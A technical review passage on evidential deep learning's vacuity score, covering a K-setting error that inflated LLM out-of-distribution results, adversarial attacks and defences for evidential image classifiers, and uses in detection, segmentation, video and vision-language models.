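Yoon and Kim's ablation study, which removed parts of their method, suggests that most of the improvement came from changes other than the mixture, such as the new loss and spectral normalization. Fixing τ at 1 and setting the weights p_k in proportion to the α_k turns the distribution back into an ordinary Dirichlet. On Dirty-MNIST, this version had an AUPR of 0.979, compared with 0.922 for the 2018 method and 0.998 for the full method, so it kept about three quarters of the gain. The choice of regularizer also mattered.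 When Yoon and Kim replaced their second squared error with a KL regularizer on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 91% to 35% and varied greatly between runs.

Yoon and Kim also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 500 to 50,000 images. Average epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew with the flexible method, but not with the 2018 method or DAEDL. The flexible method therefore avoids one symptom that Shen and colleagues identified, although Yoon and Kim acknowledge that it still needs an added regularization term to control epistemic uncertainty.

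### A fifth answer that wasn't there

Some high scores for vacuity come from how researchers calculated them. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) examines a case involving language models. An evidential language model can answer multiple-choice questions by treating the answer letters as classes and converting its raw outputs for those letters to evidence. For a question with four options, the number of classes, K, is 4.

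McNamara was trying to reproduce results for IB-EDL, an evidential method that Li and colleagues published in 2025. IB stands for "information bottleneck", a penalty on how much information the model retains about each input. The penalty is meant to stop evidence for the correct answer from growing without limit. Li and colleagues used vacuity to detect unfamiliar questions with Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, and reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.95. McNamara got similar results from the published code but not from an independent implementation.

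The published code set K to 4 for OpenBookQA, the science questions the model had trained on. It set K to 5 for ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions used as unfamiliar inputs, although 99.5% of the 7,787 ARC questions have four options. McNamara traced the setting to the code for an earlier method, Laplace-LoRA, and also found it in the code for a later one, C-LoRA.

Vacuity is K/S, where K is the number of answer options and S is the Dirichlet strength, so raising K from 4 to 5 with S unchanged multiplies vacuity by 1.25. Suppose a familiar question has a strength of 18 and an unfamiliar one has 20. With four options each, their vacuities are 0.22 and 0.20, which wrongly ranks the familiar question as slightly less familiar. If the code uses K = 5 for the unfamiliar question only, that question's vacuity rises to 0.25 and the ranking reverses, even though the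 model's evidence is the same.

Giving *every* question an extra option with no evidence doesn't have this effect. Each S rises by 1, so the vacuities become 5/19 = 0.26 and 5/21 = 0.24, and the familiar question stays ahead. McNamara proves the general rule. If m empty classes are added to every input, the new vacuity is

u′ = u(K + m) / (K + m u)

This always increases with u, so the order of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same. On ARC-Challenge, when McNamara scored every question with the same number of options, the AUROC was 0.581 for each number from four to eight. When only the unfamiliar questions had extra options, it rose to 0.851 with five options and 0.926 with eight.

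McNamara then rescored the questions with both the published code and the new implementation. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, has five real options per question. For a fair comparison, McNamara removed the questions whose correct answer was the fifth option and scored the rest with four options. The published code already used four options for the maths questions, so the five-option figures for maths come from McNamara's own test of the effect.

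| Method | Unfamiliar questions | Published code, K = 5 | Published code, K = 4 | New code, K = 5 | New code, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.840 | 0.494 |
| Standard | ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.859 | 0.581 |
| Standard | CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.845 | 0.593 |
| Standard | Maths | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.898 |
| IB-EDL | ARC-Easy | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.972 | 0.545 |
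| IB-EDL | ARC-Challenge | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.976 | 0.631 |
| IB-EDL | CommonsenseQA | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.962 | 0.687 |
| IB-EDL | Maths | 0.979 | 0.865 | 0.939 | 0.723 |

With the correct K, the standard method barely detected ARC-Easy questions when run with the published code, and did no better than chance with the new code. Detection of maths questions stayed near 0.9.

The two implementations inflate the scores in slightly different ways. In the new code, only the K in the formula changes. In the published code, the fifth class also receives the model's real evidence for the letter "E", which changes S and the predicted probabilities. Dividing entropy by its maximum for the number of classes is a common way to make scores comparable, but in the published code the AUROC of this normalized entropy was still inflated by up to 0.31.

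The new code shows that the vacuities were close together. For IB-EDL on ARC-Easy, multiplying the unfamiliar vacuities by 1.25 raised the AUROC by 0.427. So in about 43% of all pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar question, the unfamiliar question actually had the lower vacuity, but by less than 20%. When vacuities are this similar, a small error in K can make vacuity look like an almost perfect detector.

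Correcting K also leaves much less reason to prefer vacuity to the top probability. With the published code and the standard method, the top probability had AUROCs of 0.547 on ARC-Easy and 0.912 on maths, almost the same as the 0.546 and 0.918 for vacuity. For IB-EDL in the new code, the top probability did much better on maths, with an AUROC of 0.870 against 0.723 for vacuity.

McNamara criticizes only the scoring. Each affected study used the wrong K for every method, so its ranking of methods may still hold. The corrected figures come from one training run per method, and the two implementations differ by as much as 0.14. The error also doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers, because a network trained on CIFAR-10 has ten outputs whatever image it receives.

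### Near and far inputs

The corrected results differ greatly between maths and science questions. McNamara relates this difference to the distinction between near and far OOD inputs. Near inputs resemble the training data, as ARC's science questions resemble OpenBookQA's, while far inputs come from a clearly different domain, such as maths.

A low AUROC on near inputs isn't always a fault. If a model trained on one set of science questions can answer another set just as well, there may be little missing evidence to detect. McNamara repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, a newer language model, and the standard method's corrected AUROC on ARC-Easy fell to 0.376. The supposedly unfamiliar questions usually had *lower* vacuity than held-out questions from the training source, possibly because they were easier. The AUROC for maths was still 0.881.

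Yoon and Kim's CIFAR-10 results allow the same comparison for images. House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, while CIFAR-100's photographs of other animals and objects are more similar. The flexible method scored 0.94 on house numbers and 0.86 on CIFAR-100, and nearly all of its advantage over DAEDL was on house numbers. The 2018 method's vacuity scored 0.81 on both, even though house numbers differ more from the training images.

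Shen and colleagues found a larger difference for the 2018 method, using mutual information as the score and a regularizer weight of 0.0001. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROC was 0.96 for house numbers and 0.86 for photographs from Tiny-ImageNet. For the same method with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Carlotti and colleagues reported 0.75, and Yoon and Kim reported 0.81. The studies used different scores and training settings. Shen and colleagues' results improved with weaker regularizers, which suggests that the low weight contributed to their higher figure.

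Detection also depends on how hard the original classification task is. When Shen and colleagues trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.69, below the 0.74 for Tiny-ImageNet. It fell most for artificially corrupted images, from 0.99 with CIFAR-10 to a near-chance 0.51 with CIFAR-100.

The benchmark in *probly* tests far inputs on a larger scale. Its networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the far images came from a collection of plant and animal photographs and a collection of textures. The best methods, including a deep ensemble, clearly beat a single ordinary network. The 2018 evidential method and the Posterior Network were among the worst. This result counts against vacuity itself, because *probly* uses vacuity as the epistemic score for evidential networks, and far inputs should be the easiest for vacuity to detect.

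## Does vacuity rise on adversarial inputs?

House numbers and textures differ from the training images by accident, but an attacker alters an adversarial input to make the network fail. Whether vacuity still flags the input depends partly on what the attacker wants to change.

### What an attacker can aim at

Suppose a bank uses an evidential network to read the digits on cheques and sends every digit with a vacuity above 0.3 to a clerk. A forger who wants a 1 read as a 7 has to change the predicted class and also keep the vacuity low, because otherwise a clerk will see the 1. A vandal could leave the classes alone and raise the vacuity of ordinary digits until the clerks had to read everything. Someone else might lower the vacuity of a scribble that isn't a digit. Kopetzki and colleagues call attempts to change the class *label attacks* and attempts to change the uncertainty score *uncertainty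 attacks*.

An attack on the predicted label can keep vacuity low even if the attacker doesn't know about vacuity. Such attacks usually search for the change to the input that most increases a loss. As the earlier three-class example showed, evidential losses are higher for a confident mistake than for an output with no evidence, which discourages confident mistakes in training. A strong enough search should therefore find a confident mistake, which has low vacuity, rather than an output with no evidence.

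### The 2018 test

Sensoy and colleagues ran the first adversarial test of an evidential network, using handwritten digits and the five CIFAR-10 classes from their other experiments. They altered the test images at several strengths with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step label attack. They left out the deep ensemble because its training had included adversarial images.

On the digits, Monte Carlo dropout stayed the most accurate as the attack grew stronger, but it remained confident when it was wrong. The evidential network was less accurate but much less confident in its mistakes. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, it was again more uncertain than the other methods when it was wrong. The less accurate network could be safer for the bank, since a clerk would see more of the altered digits.

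This test measured predictive entropy, not vacuity. The attack also did not try to keep uncertainty low, and it was weak because it took only one step. ReLU may have weakened it further. If a network outputs 40 units of evidence for the right digit and none for the others, ReLU's gradient is zero for the other nine outputs. The attacker can then use the gradient to remove evidence for the right digit but not to add evidence for a wrong one, so one step is likely to leave little evidence of any kind. Sournac and colleagues warn that weak attacks and uninformative gradients can both make a network look more robust than it is.

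### Stronger attacks, and attacks on the score

Kopetzki and colleagues repeated the test with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps. They compared the 2018 evidential network with a Posterior Network, a Prior Network and a network distilled from an ensemble, on two image datasets and two tables of measurements. Their main score was the differential entropy of the predicted Dirichlet distribution, which is high when the distribution is spread out.

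The table gives the evidential network's results on CIFAR-10, as areas under the precision–recall curve on a 100-point scale. The unfamiliar images show house numbers. The size of an alteration is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, each treated as a list of pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, an alteration of size 0.5 changes a typical value by less than 1% of its range.

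| Size of alteration | Correct vs wrong predictions, label attack | Altered vs clean images, label attack | Familiar vs unfamiliar, score attacked on familiar images | Familiar vs unfamiliar, score attacked on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9 | – | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| 0.1 | 85.9 | 48.4 | 62.4 | 58.2 |
| 0.2 | 57.2 | 46.9 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 46.3 | 21.7 | 34.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 46.3 | 17.9 | 28.0 |
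| 4.0 | 0.3 | 42.5 | 15.6 | 21.0 |

The first column of results looks the worst but needs the most careful interpretation. Its scores make sense only if the metric treats correct predictions as the cases to find, in which case a random ranking would score the share of predictions that are correct. A successful label attack drives that share towards zero, so the scores would fall sharply even if the ranking stayed as good as before. They show that a user can't rely on low uncertainty under attack, but they don't measure how much the ranking deteriorated.

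In the second column, chance is 50 because there are equal numbers of clean and altered images. The evidential network scored slightly below chance at every size. The Posterior Network and the distilled network fell to about 31 under the largest alterations. A completely reversed ranking would score almost exactly the same, so these networks were more certain about nearly all the altered images than about the clean ones. In Kopetzki and colleagues' frog example, the altered versions had a Dirichlet strength at least as high as the original's, and so the same vacuity or lower. They report that no uncertainty measure they tried could detect these attacks.

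The last two columns show attacks on the score itself, which make either familiar photographs look unfamiliar or house numbers look familiar. Several networks fell to 15.4 in these tests, and none went lower. If 15.4 means the ranking was completely reversed, a random ranking would give about 28. By that estimate, the evidential network did worse than chance once attacks on familiar photographs reached a size of 0.5, and it fell to chance when attacks on house numbers reached 1.0.

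Two exceptions help explain the earlier optimism. The Posterior Network and the distilled network detected single-step attacks better than multi-step ones, so uncertainty can reveal a weak attack. The Posterior Network also detected large alterations to the Sensorless Drive measurements, probably because its density estimates work better on tabular data than on photographs. It scored 99 on alterations of size 4.0 but only 37 on those of size 0.5.

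### Training on attacked images

The usual defence against label attacks is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from altered images. Kopetzki and colleagues found that it made the predicted classes more robust but did not help any of the four networks detect altered images.

They also tried training on uncertainty attacks and on random noise, and checked the results with randomized smoothing, which adds noise to an image many times, takes the majority result, and calculates how much the image would have to be altered to change it. After training on label attacks, with a low level of noise, the evidential network provably recognized 97% of house numbers as unfamiliar but only 29% of CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar. With twice the noise, the figures were 8% and 84%. Training on noisy images gave a better balance, with 93% and 59% at the low noise level. Pandey and colleagues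 add that adversarial training of evidential networks is sensitive to the weight of the KL regularizer and can become ineffective.

Sournac and colleagues have since tested whether uncertainty can flag the mistakes that networks still make after adversarial training. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and measured AUGRC, the share of all inputs that a system answers wrongly, averaged as it goes from answering none of them to answering all (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, one newer training method averaged 69.9% accuracy across clean and attacked images, against 68.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Its AUGRC was still worse, at 8.00 against 7.85, because its uncertainty separated mistakes from correct answers less well. Even the strongest of three established methods could answer only 26% of attacked images with a 5% error rate allowed.

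The paper's own method, evidential adversarial training, penalizes the difference between the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters for a clean image and for an altered copy. It averaged 71.8% accuracy with an AUGRC of 6.52, better on both measures than every method it was compared with. In tests with one kind of image augmentation, replacing its evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 69.6% and worsened AUGRC from 6.67 to 7.88, so the evidential loss contributes to the method's performance.

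However, they achieve this success by rejecting inputs based on entropy, and their mathematics suggests why it may not carry over to vacuity. If an attack can change no parameter by more than about 10%, the total evidence, and therefore vacuity, stays about the same. The attack can then change the predicted class only when the top two parameters were already close, such as 60 and 50. Entropy flags such near-ties, but a vacuity threshold accepts them if both classes have plenty of evidence.

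One of their ablations is poor evidence that an evidential network without the penalty collapses under attack, because training had failed more generally. The network's accuracy averaged 20% over clean and attacked images, so its accuracy on clean images was at most about 40%, far below what evidential networks normally reach on CIFAR-10. The tests also don't include an attack on the entropy score.

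### Comparing transformed copies

A different defence leaves the trained network as it is. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, start from the idea that an alteration tuned to one exact image may stop working if the image moves slightly. Their method, conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL), has four steps:

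1. Make five copies of the input with small rotations, shifts and added noise that should not change its class.
2. Run the network on each copy and average the Dirichlet parameters.
3. Compute a conflict score C between 0 and 1. It rises when the evidence for a class varies from copy to copy, and when evidence within a copy supports competing classes, much as dissonance does.
4. Multiply every averaged parameter by exp(−δC), where δ sets the strength of the correction.

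In a simplified example with three classes and two copies, if both copies give parameters of (21, 1, 1), C is 0.01 and the vacuity stays at 0.13. If the second copy gives (1, 21, 1) instead, C is 0.43 and the vacuity rises to 0.20. Barker and colleagues set δ to 1, so the correction can raise vacuity by a factor of at most about 2.7.

The fourth step multiplies all the parameters by the same number, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities or their entropy. It does change vacuity, but vacuity can then no longer be interpreted as a share of belief, because any conflict lowers the parameter of a class without evidence from 1 to below 1, which makes the belief mass for that class negative.

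The next table shows the percentage of inputs that the system still answers when the attacker uses repeated steps. The percentage should be high for familiar images and low for the rest. "Smoothed" is an earlier defence that takes the median uncertainty over 50 noisy copies. Barker and colleagues credit it to Kopetzki and colleagues. "Averaging only" is C-EDL without steps 3 and 4.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Method | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Altered |
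|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 2018 method | 96.6 | 2.5 | 52.2 |
| | Smoothed | 96.1 | 2.4 | 48.8 |
| | Averaging only | 94.9 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| | C-EDL | 94.2 | 2.0 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 2018 method | 67.3 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| | Smoothed | 65.6 | 10.4 | 3.3 |
| | Averaging only | 60.5 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| | C-EDL | 54.7 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

C-EDL answers far fewer altered images than the 2018 method does, but most of the reduction comes from averaging over the copies. The conflict score removes less than one further percentage point on the digits and about one on CIFAR-10, where it also lowers the share of ordinary photographs answered from 61% to 55%. Barker and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary coverage as marginal, which is fair for the digits, but coverage fell from 64% to 48% on a dataset of flower photographs. Each answer also takes five passes through the network,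 so the method loses part of the speed advantage of evidential networks.

Barker and colleagues got similar results for digits and clothing when they used total evidence as the score, which ranks inputs exactly as vacuity does. The plain evidential network still gave an answer for more than half of the altered images, and C-EDL for far fewer. This is the most direct evidence here that an attack can get past a vacuity threshold.

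The threshold accounts for some of the difference. Barker and colleagues chose it to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, without using any altered images. The conference slides for their 2026 paper on the method, *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, give AUROCs for separating ordinary digits from altered images. The plain network scored 0.966 and C-EDL 0.983, a much smaller gap than the one between 52% and 16%. If these figures describe the same experiment, the altered images that the plain network answered had, on average, higher uncertainty than about 93% of the ordinary digits. A slightly stricter threshold would have rejected many of them without any transformed copies.

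The attacks were also fairly mild. On CIFAR-10 the alterations had a size of at most 0.1, the smallest that Kopetzki and colleagues tried. C-EDL also resisted single-step attacks and random black and white specks on the digits, but the paper lists only these three standard kinds of attack, and none of them accounts for the transformed copies or the conflict score. An attacker who knew the defence could look for an alteration that produces the same wrong answer on all five copies. The copies would then agree, and the correction would hardly reduce the evidence.

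## Vacuity in detection, video and vision-language models

The classifiers discussed so far give each input one label, but a car's detector draws boxes around objects, a medical network labels every pixel of a scan, and a vision-language model writes sentences about an image. Researchers have tried evidential scores in all of these systems, though the scores are not always K/S. The errors also differ, since an error may be a misplaced box or an invented object instead of a wrong class.

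### Thousands of boxes, nearly all background

An object detector scores thousands of candidate positions in an image for how likely each is to contain an object, and proposes a box at each one. It then removes duplicates and keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. Researchers count a box as correct if it overlaps enough with the labeled box around a real object. They usually measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

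If the detector looks for only one kind of object, such as drones, the evidential loss is always zero, so the network learns nothing from it unless "background" is added as a second class. With K = 1, S equals α_1, so the predicted probability is always 1 and the expected cross-entropy, ψ(S) − ψ(α_1), is zero. The KL regularizer is also zero because it resets the only parameter to 1.

In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, Golovchits and colleagues add it in two ways. One of their detectors outputs evidence for both background and drone. Another fixes the background's Dirichlet parameter at 1, which means no evidence, so that only the evidence for a drone varies:

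u = 2 / (α_drone + 1)

The predicted probability of a drone is then α_drone / (α_drone + 1), which equals 1 − u/2, so vacuity is this probability on a different scale. Because the network cannot output evidence for background, a patch of empty sky should get a vacuity near 1 however many such patches the network has trained on. High vacuity in this detector means that the network found little evidence of a drone, not that the patch is unfamiliar.

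The large share of background also affects training. Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning* that it makes evidential detectors underconfident about real objects. If 5 positions out of 10,000 contain an object, the other 9,995 dominate the average loss. Durasov and colleagues give this as a reason for changing the loss, but do not measure the underconfidence.

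Their loss gives less weight to positions that the network already predicts well. Where there is an object, it multiplies the usual term by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the object. With γ = 2, a position with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.3 gets 0.49. Empty positions get a similar weight, with a smaller penalty near an object's centre. *EvCenterNet* (Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023) had earlier dealt with the imbalance by weighting the classes.

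### An anti-drone system on three benchmarks

Golovchits and colleagues tested evidential outputs, sensor fusion and sensor gating separately. They first repaired and retrained the published systems, so the evidential versions would not look better just because of bug fixes or different training data. The table compares the ordinary and evidential versions. For the two benchmarks with several sensors, the evidential version averages the sensors' probabilities.

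| Benchmark | Input | Task | Ordinary | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiUAV600 | Thermal video | Track one drone | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| TRIDENT | Colour video, sound and radio signals | Decide whether a drone is present | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| MM-UAV | Colour and infrared video | Track several drones | 64.3 | 55.9 |

The figures for the two tracking tasks are on different scales, but higher is better for both. The MM-UAV score falls when the tracker misses a drone, draws a false box or confuses one drone with another.

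Only the classification task improved, by 4.8 percentage points. This gain was measured on 1,320 quarter-second segments from only 33 recordings, and predictions for segments from the same recording tend to be right or wrong together. When Golovchits and colleagues resampled whole recordings, the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.6 to 11.1 points.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the evidential outputs. The ordinary version combined the sensors with weights learned on clean recordings, while the evidential version weighted them equally. Equal weights may cope better with the noise that the test added to the sound and video. Another ordinary system had learned to rely entirely on video, and its accuracy fell from 100% on clean recordings to 61% on noisy ones.

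Golovchits and colleagues also tried merging the sensors with Dempster's rule, which gives a sensor less influence when its vacuity is high. Accuracy on TRIDENT was 97.5%, too close to the 97.2% from averaging to count as an improvement. On MM-UAV the tracking score was 56.6 against 55.9, from a single training run each. The rule differs most from averaging when sensors conflict, which can't happen on MM-UAV because the background parameter is fixed at 1, so neither camera can assign any belief to "no drone".

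*Gating.* A system could save computation by switching off sensors with high vacuity. On TRIDENT, the chosen settings dropped any sensor whose vacuity exceeded 0.35, which removed about 30% of the sensor inputs and lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 91.8%. The best of 664 other settings reached 98.3%, but it skipped only 3% of the inputs, and the researchers found it using the test data. Every setting that skipped more than about 13% lost at least three percentage points of accuracy. No setting saved time, because the system ran every sensor's network before deciding which outputs to ignore.

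On MM-UAV, the gate never switched off a camera. For the colour camera, vacuity was below 0.02 at 42% of candidate positions and above 0.98 at 37%, which left few intermediate values for a threshold to separate.

### How easy errors inflate the AUROC

On TRIDENT, predictive entropy separated mistakes from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.942. Vacuity scored 0.880 with averaging and 0.935 with Dempster's rule, so it was no better than entropy at ranking mistakes in the main comparisons. With gating, vacuity did better than entropy, at 0.869 against 0.813, but the gated version was much less accurate. All these figures are uncertain because the mistakes came from only four to eight of the 33 recordings.

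The thermal-video test had only five or six false detections, too few to judge vacuity. Their average vacuity was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for correct detections. Rejecting boxes with a vacuity above 0.5 removed 17 correct detections and one false one. The whole system drew boxes on 290 drone-free frames without this rejection and 117 with it, but the ordinary system drew boxes on only 80.

Golovchits and colleagues ran a larger test on MM-UAV, comparing vacuity with the ordinary detection score and treating a low score as a warning of error. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong boxes from correct ones. Confident boxes are those with a detection score of at least 0.3, the tracker's threshold.

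| Boxes included | Sensor fusion | Vacuity | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Averaging | 0.960 | 0.957 |
| All | Dempster's rule | 0.972 | 0.959 |
| Confident only | Averaging | 0.819 | 0.868 |
| Confident only | Dempster's rule | 0.818 | 0.868 |

"All" includes every box with a score above 0.001, and 85% of these boxes are errors. Most of the errors are bits of background that the detector scored too low for any user to see. They are easy to rank as errors, and they dominate the AUROC.

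A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 150 correct boxes, 800 easy errors and 50 confident errors, and only the confident errors reach the user. If vacuity ranks every easy error above every correct box but ranks the confident errors no better than chance, its AUROC is (800 × 1 + 50 × 0.5)/850, or 0.97, even though it is useless for catching the errors that the user sees.

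In the actual test, vacuity still ranked confident errors better than chance, but it showed no sign of improving on the detection score. The two may be equally good, since their confidence intervals overlap (0.77 to 0.86 for vacuity, 0.83 to 0.90 for the detection score with averaging). Similar results are unsurprising because vacuity in this detector is a rescaled drone probability, and the detection score also includes that probability.

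In one configuration, Golovchits and colleagues kept the original system's method of merging the cameras' internal features. Vacuity then scored 0.817 over all boxes but 0.492 among confident ones, which is no better than chance. Tracking also failed, scoring 0.02 instead of 64.3, and they could not isolate the cause.

They also tested whether vacuity would work better on each object by itself. They cut out the area around each detection, enlarged it and ran the same network again. Over all boxes, vacuity's AUROC fell from 0.960 to 0.714 with the network trained for averaging, and from 0.972 to 0.605 with the one trained for Dempster's rule. Part of the fall may come from the enlargement, because the network had not been trained on enlarged crops.

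### Misplaced boxes in driving scenes

Evidential scores do better in driving. Durasov and colleagues divide the area around a car into a grid viewed from above. For each cell and each class, the network outputs a parameter α for the presence of an object and a parameter β for its absence. The uncertainty is 1/(α + β), which is half the vacuity of a two-class problem, so it ranks cells in the same order as vacuity. Unlike the fixed-background drone detector, this network can output high evidence that a cell is empty.

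Each box gets the lowest uncertainty among the cells and classes inside it. Averaged over three detectors, this score separated badly placed boxes (IoU below 0.3) from the others with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for entropy and 0.57 for an ensemble of five networks. The evidential score was the best of those tested on each detector, but an AUROC of 0.62 means it separates the boxes only weakly. The comparison leaves out the ordinary detection score, which did better than vacuity on confident boxes in the drone study.

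Durasov and colleagues also averaged the uncertainty over the whole grid to recognize scenes from a different dataset, recorded in other places with other sensors. The average AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.44 for entropy and 0.57 for the ensemble, but on one of the three detectors the ensemble scored higher, 0.66 to 0.58.

A grid also gives an uncertainty where the detector draws no box, which helps because a detection score can't reveal a pedestrian the detector missed. Durasov and colleagues trained an additional network to find missed objects from the detector's internal features, probabilities and uncertainty. They report better results than with other uncertainty measures, although much of the performance comes from the additional network.

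*Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) applies vacuity to the position of a box instead of its class. Like the standard YOLOv8 it is based on, the detector divides the possible distances to each edge of a box into 16 bins. The evidential version treats the bins as classes, so each edge has its own vacuity of 16/S. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong boxes (IoU below 0.5) from correct ones. Both networks were trained on KITTI, a set of driving photographs, but not on nuScenes or MUSES, which includes bad weather.

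| Test images | Ordinary network, entropy | Evidential network, entropy | Evidential network, vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MUSES | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| nuScenes | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Evidential training helped a lot, but entropy from the evidential network beat its vacuity on all three datasets. The paper's conclusion that its uncertainty beats an entropy baseline holds only against the ordinary network's entropy. The evidential detector was also less accurate on KITTI, with a mean average precision (a standard accuracy measure for detectors) of 86.3 against 91.0. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues do not report confident boxes separately, so easy errors may have raised these AUROCs as well.

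Using bins as classes also changes what vacuity measures. If an edge lies at 5.3, the loss rewards evidence for bin 5 with a weight of 0.7 and for bin 6 with a weight of 0.3. When either bin is the target, the KL regularizer penalizes evidence for the other. An edge between two bins is therefore like an image with an ambiguous label, and it should have higher vacuity than an edge exactly on a bin, even if the network has trained on thousands of similar edges. The regularizer's weight never exceeds 0.1 in this part of the loss, because training collapsed at full weight.

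### Mapping uncertainty within an image

Segmentation networks classify every pixel, so an evidential version can produce a map of vacuity to compare with a map of errors. *Progressive Uncertainty-Guided Evidential U-KAN for Trustworthy Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) makes this comparison for an evidential network on CVC-ClinicDB, a set of colon polyp images. It reports that the uncertainty maps closely resembled the errors for all the models compared, so the resemblance is not a reason to prefer the evidential one.

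A visual match between uncertainty and error is also weak evidence in segmentation. Errors tend to occur along the edge of a polyp, where the correct label is hardest to decide, and nearly any uncertainty score will rise there. *GRC-ProbNet* (2026) measures the match for heart scans, though it does not test vacuity. The correlation with the error map was 0.521 for entropy, 0.510 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.408 for a map based on KL divergence. Correlations like these would be more useful than pictures for comparing vacuity with entropy.

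A network that gives one label to a whole image has no vacuity for individual pixels. Jeong and colleagues construct a map for such networks from attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to each class. They scale each attribution map to run from 0 to 1, and calculate the vacuity at a pixel as

u(pixel) = 1 − Σ_k b_k × A_k(pixel)

where b_k is the whole image's belief mass for class k and A_k is the attribution map for that class. In one of their examples, a photograph of a cat has a belief of 0.35 in "cat" and 0.37 in "dog", with a vacuity of 0.28. A pixel that matters fully to both classes gets 0.28, and a pixel that matters to neither gets 1. No pixel can have a lower vacuity than the image as a whole.

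The map therefore shows which pixels the network did *not* use. A blank wall behind the cat would get a high value even if nothing about it was unfamiliar. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is also limited because it spreads a single result for the whole image over its pixels. If a dog's face is clear and its body is partly hidden, the network might have a vacuity of 0.1 on the face alone and 0.7 on the body alone, but the map can't recover these values. Running the network on 50 separate regions could recover them, but it would take 50 passes.

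To test the maps, they deleted pixels in order of vacuity and measured how the network's uncertainty changed. Deleting low-vacuity pixels first raised uncertainty more than deleting high-vacuity ones first. With their main attribution method, the average difference was 0.42 on handwritten digits, 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on brain scans. This supports the attribution maps because the pixels they mark as important affect the network's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that evidence was missing where the vacuity map is high.

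Another of their examples shows a weakness in vacuity. A photograph contains a parachutist and the Statue of Liberty, and the network has no class for statues. It assigns a belief of 0.47 to "parachute" and 0.33 to "church", and the vacuity is only 0.21. The statue resembles a church tower, so the network treats it as evidence for a church. Vacuity alone would therefore not alert a user to the unknown object, although the high dissonance of 0.65 would still give a warning.

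### Unknown actions in video

The same problem arises in video when an action falls outside the training classes. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, Bao, Yu and Kong (2021) developed an evidential method that recognizes known actions and rejects unknown ones. They identify static bias as an obstacle, in which a network relies on the scenery instead of the movement. For example, a network that associates pools with swimming might output plenty of evidence for "swimming", and therefore low vacuity, when someone is cleaning a pool, even though that action is new to it.

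Bao and colleagues therefore added a training component that discourages reliance on static cues, along with a new regularizer for the evidential loss. They report consistent gains across several standard video networks and benchmarks. Like the image detectors that train on artificial unfamiliar examples, the method depends on more than the basic evidential loss.

Their method assumes one action per clip. *Open Set Action Recognition via Multi-Label Evidential Learning* (2023) extends the approach to scenes with several people or several actions at once. A single Dirichlet distribution is a poor fit for these scenes because its classes compete. If someone is walking and talking on a phone, it treats strong evidence for both actions as conflicting. The later method gives each action its own Beta distribution, a Dirichlet distribution with two classes, here "present" and "absent". Evidence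 for walking then doesn't lower the predicted probability of talking, and each action can have its own vacuity.

### Vision-language models without evidential training

Vision-language models are so large that retraining them with an evidential loss is often impractical. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, instead read evidence from the last layer of an ordinarily trained model. This layer scores every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) by multiplying each of the model's internal features by a weight and adding up the products.

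The method has four steps:

1. Treat each feature's contribution to a candidate's score as evidence, after subtracting averages so that the evidence is as small as the model's weights allow.
2. For each candidate j, add up the positive contributions as evidence for it, e_j⁺, and the negative ones as evidence against it, e_j⁻.
3. Convert each total e to a belief mass, 1 − exp(−e). One unit of evidence gives 0.63 and three units give 0.95.
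4. Combine the masses with Dempster's rule to get two scores, conflict and ignorance, and average each over the tokens of the answer.

Conflict is high when a candidate has strong evidence both for and against it. Ignorance is Σ_j exp(−e_j⁻), so it is high when there is little evidence against the candidates. With three candidates, ignorance is 3 when there is no opposing evidence and 0.15 when there are three units of evidence against each. Ignorance plays the role of vacuity, but unlike K/S it ignores supporting evidence, and no training loss has shaped the evidence it uses.

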